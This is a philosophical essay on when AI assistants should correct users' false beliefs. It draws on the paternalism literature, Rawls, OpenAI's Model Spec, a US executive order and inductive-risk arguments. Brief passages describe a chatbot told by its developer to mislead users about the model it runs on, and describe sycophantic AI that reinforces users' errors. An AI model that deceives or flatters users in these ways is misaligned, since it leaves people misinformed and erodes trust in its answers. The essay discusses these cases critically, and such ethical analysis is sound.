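Groll also argues that the doctor could do exactly as Bob wishes and still disrespect him. She might count his wish as one part of his good, find that it tips the balance, and tell him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly object that the decision was never hers to make. Groll says the doctor should treat Bob's will as "structurally decisive", meaning it settles the matter as an order would, whatever she thinks would be good for him. Another patient, Carl, is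 too confused to make the decision. His wishes still count, but only as part of what is good for him. If they outweigh everything else, they are "substantially decisive".

An assistant could make the same mistake as Bob's doctor. If it agreed to write the traveller's beach list only after working out that humouring her would do no harm, it would be treating her like Carl.

Groll thinks Bob has authority over what happens to him, but not over what is true. Bob's demand keeps its force when the doctor finds evidence that it is bad for him, but the more evidence she finds against a claim of his, the less reason she has to believe it. It would make no sense for her to say that she knew his claim was false but had some reason to believe it because he had made it. She can therefore respect his refusal and still dispute his estimate of the risk. Groll says in a note that she can also respect his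 refusal and still think she ought to try to change his mind.

### Correction as distrust

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why people may resent help that they didn't ask for. He thinks paternalists do wrong by substituting their own judgement for another person's in the belief that theirs is better. How wrong this is depends on which of three powers they interfere with. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink:

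- She could keep him ignorant of alcohol and its appeal. This interferes with "recognition", the power to see an end as worth considering at all.
- She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking, which interferes with "discrimination", the power to choose among possible ends.
- If he already wants to stay sober, she could hide the fact that a heavy-drinking friend has invited him out. This interferes with "satisfaction", the power to pursue an end he has chosen.

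Cholbi finds the last of these the least objectionable, other things being equal, because the mother shares her son's aim and doubts only his ability to pursue it. An assistant that corrects a belief about means is also concerned with how the user pursues an end they have chosen, but unlike the mother, it deceives nobody. Cholbi holds that people who openly offer reasons can usually avoid the charge of paternalism, because they let the other person judge those reasons. Withholding information for someone's own benefit, however, can itself be paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, similarly argues that trying to persuade people in moral disagreements is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. An assistant that keeps quiet because it thinks a user couldn't cope with the facts also shows distrust.

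Giving reasons can still be insulting. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that rational persuasion is sometimes paternalistic when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the evidence, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on the other person's business. Cholbi takes up the point and describes someone who overwhelms another person with considerations while subtly hurrying them to decide. An assistant might give similar offence by putting six paragraphs about the southern hemisphere before the packing list.

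Other philosophers accept that such persuasion can be wrong but disagree with Tsai about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will, which suggests that an assistant should stop when the user says she has heard enough. Bondy (2024) replies in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. On each of these accounts, a lecture is much easier to object to than one relevant sentence.

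Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, raises a harder problem for anyone who objects to distrust. If I believe that you are likely to choose irrationally, and my belief is true and supported by the evidence, it is hard to see what is morally wrong with my believing it. Enoch argues that moral considerations don't change what I ought to believe in such a case, and he tries to explain why paternalism is wrong without faulting the belief. Groll had earlier held that it is usually wrong to act paternalistically even on a justified belief about someone's poor judgement, but admitted that explaining why was "a hard question".

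Cholbi answers that respecting people's ability to reason means respecting it even though it sometimes fails. We should therefore require strong evidence before judging someone incompetent, and partly set aside the evidence we have, much as a judge sets aside hearsay.

Enoch seems right about particular facts. An assistant knows that June is a winter month in Melbourne, and it wouldn't show the traveller more respect by pretending otherwise. The traveller's mistake isn't evidence of poor reasoning, since someone who reasons perfectly can be wrong about the seasons. Cholbi's restraint makes more sense for general judgements about a person. An assistant would insult a user on weak evidence if it inferred from a few spelling mistakes that she couldn't be trusted with money, and then questioned all her financial plans.

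### Is an unrequested correction epistemic paternalism?

Some philosophers call interference that aims to improve people's beliefs "epistemic paternalism." Alvin Goldman wrote about it in 1991, using examples such as rules that keep certain evidence from jurors because it might mislead them. In this narrow sense, epistemic paternalists withhold evidence from people, without their consent, to make them more likely to believe the truth. An assistant that corrects a user does nearly the opposite, because it adds evidence.

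In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended a broader definition, under which someone interferes with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

The first condition is the hardest for an unrequested correction to meet. Inquiry here means how people choose to gather and weigh information. The traveller can read a remark about the season, check or ignore it, and carry on as before. A correction is more plausibly interference if she has said she doesn't want to know something, as patients sometimes do about a diagnosis, because she cannot unread the answer.

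An unrequested correction usually meets the second condition, since the assistant hasn't asked whether the user wants it. The assistant can avoid this if the user has given it a standing instruction to point out mistakes. Asking permission first works less well, because a user who reads "Would you like me to check the season?" has already learned that something may be wrong.

Whether a correction meets the third condition depends on the assistant's purpose. An assistant that mentions the winter so that the traveller will be comfortable improves her beliefs only to help her reach her own goal. An assistant that corrected every error it noticed for the sake of truth would fit the definition much better. If a company made its assistant correct users only to avoid lawsuits, the corrections wouldn't be paternalistic, because they wouldn't be for the users' benefit.

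A short correction that serves the user's plan is therefore at most a marginal case. Three other things an assistant might do raise different problems:

- Withholding information is Goldman's central case. An assistant does this if it leaves a weak study out of its answer for fear that the user will make too much of it. The user can't easily object, because she doesn't know that anything is missing.
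- Nudging changes what people do without changing the options open to them, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. It need not improve anyone's beliefs. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy.
- Refusing to help leaves the user's beliefs alone but removes an option. If the assistant refuses because it thinks that she judges badly, it resembles Groll's Eleanor, an employer who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' own good after they have unanimously opposed the ban.

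Even a clear case of epistemic paternalism might be justified. Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that its defenders must first explain why better beliefs are valuable, and that they face a dilemma whether they appeal to well-being or to the value of knowledge itself. An assistant can largely avoid this problem by correcting only the beliefs a user's plan depends on, because it can then justify the correction by a goal the user already has.

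### Koralus's tutor

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) proposes that assistants support people's own inquiries instead of steering their choices. He fears that AI systems that routinely frame our decisions will give us "autocomplete for life". The public could hardly hold anyone to account for personalised nudges, since each user would see different ones. People who saw every decision through one system's model of the world would also have fewer chances to discover where the model was wrong.

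Koralus's alternative is an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure students face the main questions and reach a considered view of their own, rather than trying to win them over to a particular view. Koralus illustrates this with someone who thinks knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks about a person who looks at a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Most people decide this person doesn't know the time, so they change their minds about what knowledge is. Koralus thinks the new view is fully theirs, whoever raised the question.

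He says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" if it would survive an appropriate range of questions ("erotetic" means "about questions"). People needn't work through all the questions, because doing so would leave them unable to decide anything. A diner in a hurry might order fish from a good restaurant nearby, and would probably order the same after long reflection. If the delivery app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, the diner may order that instead, out of a fear of missing out that wouldn't survive a moment's thought.

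Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate people too. He requires the assistant to seek the truth and try to help the user do the same. He also accepts that the tutor's opinion will guide which questions the student faces, even though a beginner may not know what that opinion is. This doesn't worry him, because the student remains free to answer differently.

The arrangement suits philosophy, where tutor and student can both think carefully and still disagree, but it suits plain facts less well. Suppose an assistant that knows the season asks the traveller what weather she expects in Melbourne. She may take the hint, in which case the assistant has corrected her indirectly, or she may miss it and pack the swimsuits. An adult may also find being quizzed more patronising than being told. If the assistant states its belief plainly, she can check it or argue with it.

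Koralus's account allows such statements. He gives the trivial example of someone who changes their mind autonomously by looking outside and seeing that it is raining. A fact that the user can easily check works in much the same way. Questions are more useful when the assistant doesn't know the answer, such as whether the traveller is going to a heated pool.

### Telling, pressing and overriding

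The arguments from autonomy and respect give an assistant strong reasons not to override a competent user's choice, and good reasons not to keep pressing someone who has understood the correction and rejected it. They are compatible with correcting the user once. A better argument against doing so is that users may defer too readily to AI. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), they may assume that an AI system has already considered their reasons, and may therefore set those reasons aside more completely than they would for a human expert. The traveller might drop a sensible plan because she wrongly assumes that the assistant knew about the pool.

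Longer explanations won't necessarily solve this. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites research in which people given complex explanations either ignored them or trusted the system too much just because it offered one. An assistant can do more by saying what it doesn't know. "June is winter there, so unless you'll mostly be indoors you may want a coat" gives the traveller the fact and reminds her that she knows things about the trip that the assistant doesn't.

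Silence also affects what people believe, especially if the assistant keeps helping. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that when a system chooses information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident in it without getting closer to the truth. An assistant that heads its list "Essentials for a Melbourne summer" therefore reinforces the traveller's mistake about the season. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system should at least not worsen the factual errors that shape people's preferences, a standard that even a defender of deference could accept. The assistant could meet it by listing swimsuits and sandals without mentioning summer. That would be harder if the traveller then asked for outdoor restaurants and the best beach for sunbathing, since each helpful answer would seem to confirm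 her mistake.

A user can also tell the assistant not to comment on her plans. On Groll's account, the assistant shouldn't set aside this instruction about how she wants to be helped merely because it thinks a correction would do her good. But Taylor's account of consent suggests that the instruction covers only the kinds of risk she had in mind when she gave it. A woman who asks for silence about her packing has accepted the risk of something like a cold week in Melbourne, but she hasn't agreed to the assistant staying silent if her glass contains petrol.

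## The case for correcting only settled facts, and the rules that adopt it

Nobody seriously disputes that June is a winter month in Melbourne, which is partly why it is hard to object to an assistant mentioning it in one sentence. Other beliefs about how to achieve a goal are less settled. Suppose a sixty-year-old man asks an assistant to help him arrange a yearly PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer, because he is sure it will help him live longer. A large European trial found fewer deaths from prostate cancer among men invited for testing, but a large American trial did not. Testing also leads some men to have treatment they didn't need, which can leave them impotent or incontinent. An assistant that flatly told this man he was wrong would be siding with some experts against others, and perhaps with people who fear the treatment more than the disease.

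A middle view between correction and deference treats these two cases differently. It holds that an assistant should correct a user about settled facts, which the relevant experts, working independently, no longer seriously dispute, but not about contested facts, on which informed experts or competent official bodies still disagree. Telling the man that PSA tests are a mistake might well favour a particular way of life, whereas telling the traveller about the season does not, because people of every religion and political party can look up Melbourne's weather and find the same thing.

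### Rawls on disagreement and science

John Rawls defends a similar line for political argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argues that intelligent, sincere people in free societies go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life partly because of what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties of reasoning about hard questions. The evidence may conflict, concepts may be vague, and people who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Their experience of life also affects how they read the evidence. Two well-informed men can therefore disagree about the PSA test without either being careless.

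Rawls concludes that reasonable people will always hold many different comprehensive doctrines, and that using state power to impose one of them is unreasonable. When citizens and officials argue about the constitution or basic justice, they owe one another reasons that the others could reasonably accept, which Rawls calls public reason. They can't rest their case on scripture or on elaborate economic theories still in dispute, but they can appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

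"Controversial" could mean disputed among scientists or among the public. If public dispute were enough, a determined minority could remove any fact from political argument by denying it, and an assistant that followed the same rule couldn't tell users how old the Earth is. Defenders of the middle view must therefore mean disagreement among experts, and they need a way to recognise it.

Stating settled facts can still draw people away from some ways of life. If every assistant told its users that horoscopes don't predict the future, fewer people would live by them. Rawls deals with this problem by distinguishing neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour any comprehensive doctrine. It would be neutral in effect only if its policies didn't influence which doctrines win followers, and Rawls thinks no state can achieve that. An assistant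 can't either, so the most its developer can promise is not to try to promote a way of life through the choice of facts the assistant mentions.

Rawls also considers believers who claim that reason can fully establish their religion. He would tell them that they are wrong about what reason can establish, but notes that this doesn't mean calling their religion false. An assistant could similarly tell a Jehovah's Witness that no publicly available evidence shows that eternal life depends on refusing blood, and leave open whether it does.

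### From the state to one person's assistant

Rawls meant public reason only for fundamental political questions. People thinking about their own lives may use whatever reasons they like, and so may churches, universities and clubs in their internal affairs. But those who use political power must be able to justify it to everyone, because it is coercive and belongs to all citizens together. An assistant that gives a man its opinion of PSA tests doesn't force anything on him. His doctor can give him a frank opinion without wronging him, and Rawls's argument alone is no reason to hold the assistant to a stricter standard.

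The number of people an assistant advises is a better reason for the stricter standard. A doctor has perhaps a few thousand patients, who can find another doctor with different opinions, but a few companies supply the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. If one of these companies builds a view on a contested question into its assistant, all its users may get it, and many won't know that informed people disagree.

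In another respect, an assistant has more freedom than a citizen in a political debate, who needs reasons that everyone could accept. The assistant's advice only has to make sense to the person who receives it. If a Catholic couple asks for help planning a wedding, the assistant can reason from their church's rules without showing that a Buddhist would accept them.

An adviser also can't set contested questions aside as easily as citizens, who can leave a disputed theory out of their arguments and still vote. The man considering the PSA test has to decide whether to have it, and if the assistant stays silent, he will decide with more confidence than the evidence supports. The assistant can instead tell him about the two trials. This corrects his certainty that the test would help, but it does so with a settled fact, because experts on both sides agree that the question is disputed. So the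 middle view should stop an assistant from taking a side in such disputes, but not from describing them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec in October 2025

OpenAI's rules for its models come close to the middle view. When OpenAI introduced an earlier edition of its Model Spec in February 2025, it compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" and wanted them to help users make their own best decisions. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, and explains what this means for different kinds of question:

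- If a user asks a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- If a user mentions a taste, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, the assistant should chat about it and respect the user's preference.
- If a user asks a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

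OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality about values for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the assistant should clearly say it is wrong.

It also treats facts differently from the middle view, because it has no threshold at which a fact counts as settled. The assistant should give each perspective attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The man with the PSA test would hear about both trials, and someone who asked whether the Earth is flat would hear almost nothing in favour of the idea. The assistant doesn't have to label every claim as settled or contested, but it still has to judge how much support each claim has.

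Where no valid opposing view exists, OpenAI wants a plain answer without "false neutrality". The assistant may explain that a theory or practice has "no supporting factual evidence", but it should not condemn the practice wholesale or try to persuade the user. Like Rawls in his reply to the believers, OpenAI distinguishes commenting on the evidence from campaigning against the belief. The distinction is hard to apply, because giving people evidence is often the best way to persuade them. A sensible reading is that the assistant may present the evidence and should then stop. Users can lift this limit by asking to be persuaded, as in OpenAI's example, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

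OpenAI allows but doesn't require the assistant to say that a practice lacks evidence, but another rule makes some corrections mandatory. By default, the assistant must not deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which OpenAI calls lying by omission. OpenAI also lists concealing relevant facts as one way an assistant might steer users towards an agenda. The assistant can therefore break the rules by deferring to a user's belief, even if everything it writes is true. By default, the assistant should also voice its concern when it notices a likely mistake in a user's plan, and then respect the user's decision.

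OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with users or pleasing them ahead of accuracy. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question or which side they take. The assistant can show that it understands why someone holds a belief, but it shouldn't adopt the belief just to agree with them.

Users and developers can switch off much of this. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with fixed "root" rules first, then its own system messages, then instructions from developers, who build products on its models, and then those from users. The rules on objectivity, lying and sycophancy are "user-level" defaults, which a developer or user can override, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual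 stance should have to ask for it. A satirist can get made-up government statistics by asking for them, but the assistant should still tell someone who merely sounds like a believer in the flat Earth that it is round.

Developers' power is more worrying, because their instructions outrank the user's and the user may never see them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this answer as compliant, though it notes that misleading people with its models may violate its separate usage policies. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT. Other companies' customisations of it must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

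### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The text now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous text and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking of instructions is essentially the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules.

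*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, under the value of honesty, GPT should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but GPT should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that chatbots have drawn growing criticism for flattering their users.

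The new version also covers what GPT remembers about users, which gives it many more clues about what they would like to hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that GPT should keep what a user has said apart from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, if a student once asked for an essay praising herbal medicine, GPT should not assume she wants a herbalist's opinion on her next chest infection. Preferences inferred from context can never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. OpenAI's stated aim is that users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made an answer worse.

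The value most relevant to correction is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally, or tries only to please, is of little help in situations its users didn't foresee. It also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which substitutes the model's judgement for the user's.

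OpenAI wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. If someone wants to send an angry email that they may regret, GPT can tell them so. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

OpenAI thus lets GPT decide what to mention by considering, as Williams does, where better-informed deliberation would lead the user. GPT can't act on its conclusion without the user's agreement, so it could advise Yudkowsky's Fred about the boxes but not choose one for him.

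OpenAI says only that GPT can raise such considerations "when appropriate", and people would disagree about what is appropriate in some cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

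### Truthful and neutral AI in US federal agencies

The US government has adopted a similar pair of requirements for the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The "truth-seeking" principle requires them to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

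The truth-seeking principle resembles the middle view, since it requires an assistant to be truthful where the facts are reliable and to admit uncertainty where they are not. Rawls's reasons for neutrality also apply more directly to a government agency than to a private company. Someone who consults a chatbot on a tax agency's website can't switch to another agency, and the agency can force them to pay.

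The order is less neutral than its principles, however. It singles out one ideology by name and counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers use these concepts to make factual claims, which they test. Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether employers discriminate against black applicants, and it summarises experiments in which researchers sent employers matching applications under different names. One official might praise the answer as truthful while another objects to it as ideological, and the order includes no method for settling the disagreement.

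In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and complaints, and doesn't specify which facts suppliers should treat as settled. Neither the order nor the guidance applies to assistants that companies sell to the public.

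### A dosing schedule for pills that do not work

Suppose a woman who is about to spend three weeks in Ghana asks ChatGPT for a weekly dosing schedule for homeopathic malaria pills. She wants to avoid malaria, which can be fatal. Homeopaths usually dilute their remedies until little or none of the original substance remains, and there is no good evidence that these pills prevent malaria. Her request assumes that the pills work, which is a false presupposition, a false claim that a question takes for granted.

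The October 2025 rules settle much of this case. Whether the pills prevent malaria is a factual question, so ChatGPT can't treat her belief as a matter of taste. It can't give her a "malaria protection plan", because this would mislead her. It also can't just repeat the directions on the packet, because even if they are accurate, it would be withholding the fact most likely to change her understanding of what she is doing. If she adds that she has trusted homeopathy for twenty years, ChatGPT can be tactful, but it has to give her the same facts.

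ChatGPT could meet these requirements in two sentences: "There's no good evidence that these pills protect against malaria at any dose. A travel clinic can prescribe drugs that do." It doesn't need to lecture the user on the history of homeopathy, and OpenAI's rule against wholesale condemnation would discourage doing so.

The rules are less clear about whether ChatGPT should then provide the schedule. OpenAI wants its models to carry out users' requests unless a higher rule forbids it, and many of the fixed rules concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm or breaking the law. The pills themselves are probably harmless, but the danger is that she will take them instead of a drug that works. ChatGPT can ask whether she plans to take both or rely on the pills alone. If she plans to take both, it can safely tell her what the packet recommends. If she plans to rely on the pills alone, a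 weekly schedule may make them look more like medicine and weaken the warning.

It is also unclear how far ChatGPT may go if she replies that doctors always say that about homeopathy. OpenAI promises ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but she already has the information and doesn't believe it. The rule against trying to persuade her suggests that ChatGPT should stop. But this fact is important enough that there is a good case for trying to change her mind, as doctors must when patients misunderstand the risks of a clinical trial. She has invited a reply by objecting, so ChatGPT could reasonably answer her objection and then leave the decision to her.

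She could also write, "Don't tell me whether they work, just give me the schedule." Because the rule against withholding information is a user-level default, she can explicitly switch it off. But like the traveller who wants no comments on her packing, she may not have had such a serious risk in mind. The rules don't specify how much she must understand before ChatGPT can follow her instruction as written.

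Now suppose she asks the same question on the website of a shop that sells the pills and has built its chatbot on OpenAI's model. The shop has told the chatbot to answer questions about doses and never to discuss whether a product works. She hasn't agreed to this instruction and can't see it. The shop is the developer, so its instructions outrank hers, and the example of Fred suggests that the chatbot should obey. A higher rule about physical harm might prevent this, or the shop might be violating OpenAI's usage policies, but the rules on honesty alone don't guarantee that she will hear the truth.

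The October 2026 version clarifies some of these answers. If GPT remembers that she likes homeopathy, it still can't assume that she wants a homeopath's view of malaria. It can mention the risk of infection as a consequence she has overlooked, but it can't quietly give her a schedule for a prescription drug instead, even if it is confident that she would prefer one once she knew the facts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also list an August 2026 change that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem her request poses.

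If she worked for a federal agency and asked an assistant the agency had bought, the executive order would require it to answer factual questions truthfully. The order would clearly forbid the assistant from telling her that the pills prevent malaria. But the truth-seeking principle doesn't mention omissions, so a supplier could argue that the assistant complies if it accurately repeats the packet's directions. On this point, OpenAI's rule against withholding material information is stricter than the order.

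The case would be harder if she had asked about glucosamine, a supplement often taken for painful knees. Trials have given conflicting results, and some medical bodies recommend a prescription form while others advise against taking it at all, so ChatGPT couldn't truthfully say that no evidence supports it. Under the October 2025 rules, ChatGPT should describe the main views in proportion to their support, and it could give her the usual dose without misleading her. But careful experts might disagree about how much support each view has, and OpenAI's rules give no method for choosing between their assessments.

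## Whether any correction is neutral when experts or values divide

The middle view depends on a boundary between settled and contested facts. A sceptic can agree that June is a winter month in Melbourne and still doubt that anyone can draw this boundary neutrally. Evidence comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough before an assistant tells a user "this doesn't work". The sceptic argues that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question about values. If so, an assistant will often apply somebody's values when it corrects a factual belief, even if it carefully avoids questioning the user's goals.

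### Inductive risk

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic version of this argument. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thinks how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

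Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that earlier philosophers tried to protect science from personal and cultural bias by separating the discovery of ideas from their justification, which was to rest only on reason and evidence. If Rudner is right, values also affect justification.

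Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent confident that a remedy does not work. Telling the user so has a 10 per cent chance of putting them off something useful, while staying silent has a 90 per cent chance of letting them go on using something useless. Let *D* be the harm of wrongly discouraging a useful remedy and *A* the harm of wrongly allowing a useless one. Speaking has an expected harm of 0.1*D* and silence one of 0.9*A*, so the assistant should speak only if *D* is less than nine times *A*. The table uses invented figures for two remedies.

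| Remedy | *D* | *A* | Expected harm of speaking | Expected harm of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cream for a sore knee | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Homeopathic pills in place of malaria drugs | 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 900 |

The assistant should give a warning only if its confidence exceeds *D*/(*D* + *A*), which is about 95 per cent for the cream and 2 per cent for the pills. If its confidence is the same in both cases and falls between those figures, it should warn the traveller about the pills and say nothing about the cream.

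The result depends heavily on the figures for harm, and people would choose different ones. If the person with the sore knee is short of money and hates being fooled, *A* might be 5, and the threshold would fall to 80 per cent. The assistant should then speak up about the cream, although the evidence hasn't changed. A company that sets one threshold for all its users has to choose whose figures to use. If it mainly fears lawsuits over useless treatments, it may set the threshold too low for users who would gladly risk a few pounds on a small chance of relief.

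The argument has less force at the extremes. An assistant is so unlikely to be wrong about the season in Melbourne that no plausible estimate of harm would make silence the better choice. The harm an error could cause can also help determine whether an assistant should raise a doubt, but the evidence limits how strongly it can honestly express that doubt. If it were only 2 per cent confident that the malaria pills were useless, the stakes might justify warning that they could fail, but not saying that they don't work.

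### Claims that mix facts and values

Some factual claims contain a value judgement. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim "mixed" if it asserts a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a view about what is good or bad. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is mixed because measuring well-being requires some idea of what it means for a life to go well.

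Words such as "safe" and "effective" also combine facts with value judgments. Suppose trials show that a pill shortens a cold by seven hours on average and gives one person in twenty a headache. Two doctors could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the pill is effective, because one doesn't think seven hours is worth the trouble. If a user calls the pill effective and an assistant replies that it isn't, the assistant is mostly telling the user how much seven hours should matter.

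The assistant can usually avoid this by giving the figures and letting the user judge them. It can't remove every value judgement, because the researchers had to decide which symptoms mattered and when a cold was over. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, because people want science to tell them about things they care about. She asks researchers to disclose the value judgements, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people they affect.

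A claim can mix fact and value without being contested. "Petrol is unsafe to drink" depends on the judgement that poisoning is bad, which almost everyone shares. But an assistant needs to be careful with the word "safe" when the user might reasonably accept a risk that other people would refuse.

### Choosing which falsehoods to mention

Even an assistant that stated only settled facts would have to choose among them. Two people might ask for help with letters to a newspaper about nuclear power. The supporter wrongly believes that nobody died as a result of the Chernobyl disaster, and the opponent wrongly believes that a power station can explode like an atom bomb. If the assistant corrects only the opponent, it helps one side more than the other, even if everything it writes is true.

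In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi accepts that speakers must decide what to emphasise and simplify, but he objects when they hold back evidence to steer people to a conclusion. For example, if research supports two broad claims, scientists might publicise only the one that will lead the public to the view they favour. Joshi thinks they should instead give a representative summary of the evidence, so that people can decide for themselves what it supports.

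His main argument for this is that withheld evidence may bear on questions the speaker hasn't considered. In his example, Mustard rightly believes that Wadsworth murdered Green. He wants Peacock to believe it too, so he doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder but doesn't realize that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. She would have worked this out from the sighting, because she knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. Mustard couldn't foresee this because he didn't know what Peacock knew, and an assistant usually knows even less about what its users know.

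Assistants select facts differently for different people. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models four questions about quitting smoking. They posed as twelve kinds of user, who differed in life stage, claimed expertise and smoking history, and collected 2,880 answers. Every model mentioned approved prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six gave fewer facts to users who claimed healthcare expertise.

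Some of this variation may be sensible, since US regulators haven't approved these drugs for people under eighteen and a nurse may not need the basics. But a teenager who doesn't hear about the drugs can't ask a doctor about them, and a nurse may have forgotten something. Neither user can see what the assistant told other people.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A defender of correction can reply that the assistant could give probabilities instead of verdicts. It could say that the cream has about a one in ten chance of helping, and each person with a sore knee could weigh that chance against the price. This removes much of the difficulty, because the company no longer has to choose one threshold for everybody.

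Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele argues that practical pressures force these advisers to make value judgements when they communicate their results.

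An assistant faces similar pressures. If its evidence suggests a chance of between 5 and 20 per cent, it has to decide whether to give the range, say "one in ten" or write "unlikely". People may take a small chance of success as encouragement or as a polite way of saying no.

Value judgements can also affect the data behind a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas discusses experiments in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who worries more about missing a real cancer risk than about needless regulation will tend to count more of the doubtful slides as tumours. An assistant that reports the final figure passes on these judgements, usually without knowing about them.

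Even so, probabilities are better than verdicts. Few people would change their plans if told that a cream had a 12 per cent chance of working instead of 10, but many would if told "it may work" instead of "it doesn't work".

### Stating assumptions and keeping one standard

Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. He thought scientists who ignored these judgements would still make them, only haphazardly. An assistant could tell the person with the sore knee, "I'd skip the cream, assuming you'd mind wasting the money more than missing a small chance of relief." The user could then reject the assumption without disputing the evidence.

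Stating assumptions works well for one or two that a user might not share. But any answer depends on many more, and listing them all would make the fact the user needed hard to find. So an assistant has to choose which assumptions to state, much as it has to choose which falsehoods to correct. It may also be unaware of some of its assumptions, because training can give a model habits that nobody intended.

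Another reply is that an assistant should apply the same standard of evidence to every user and every side. It would correct both people writing about nuclear power if their mistakes mattered equally to their letters. Outsiders can test for this fairness by changing only what the user reveals about themselves and comparing the answers.

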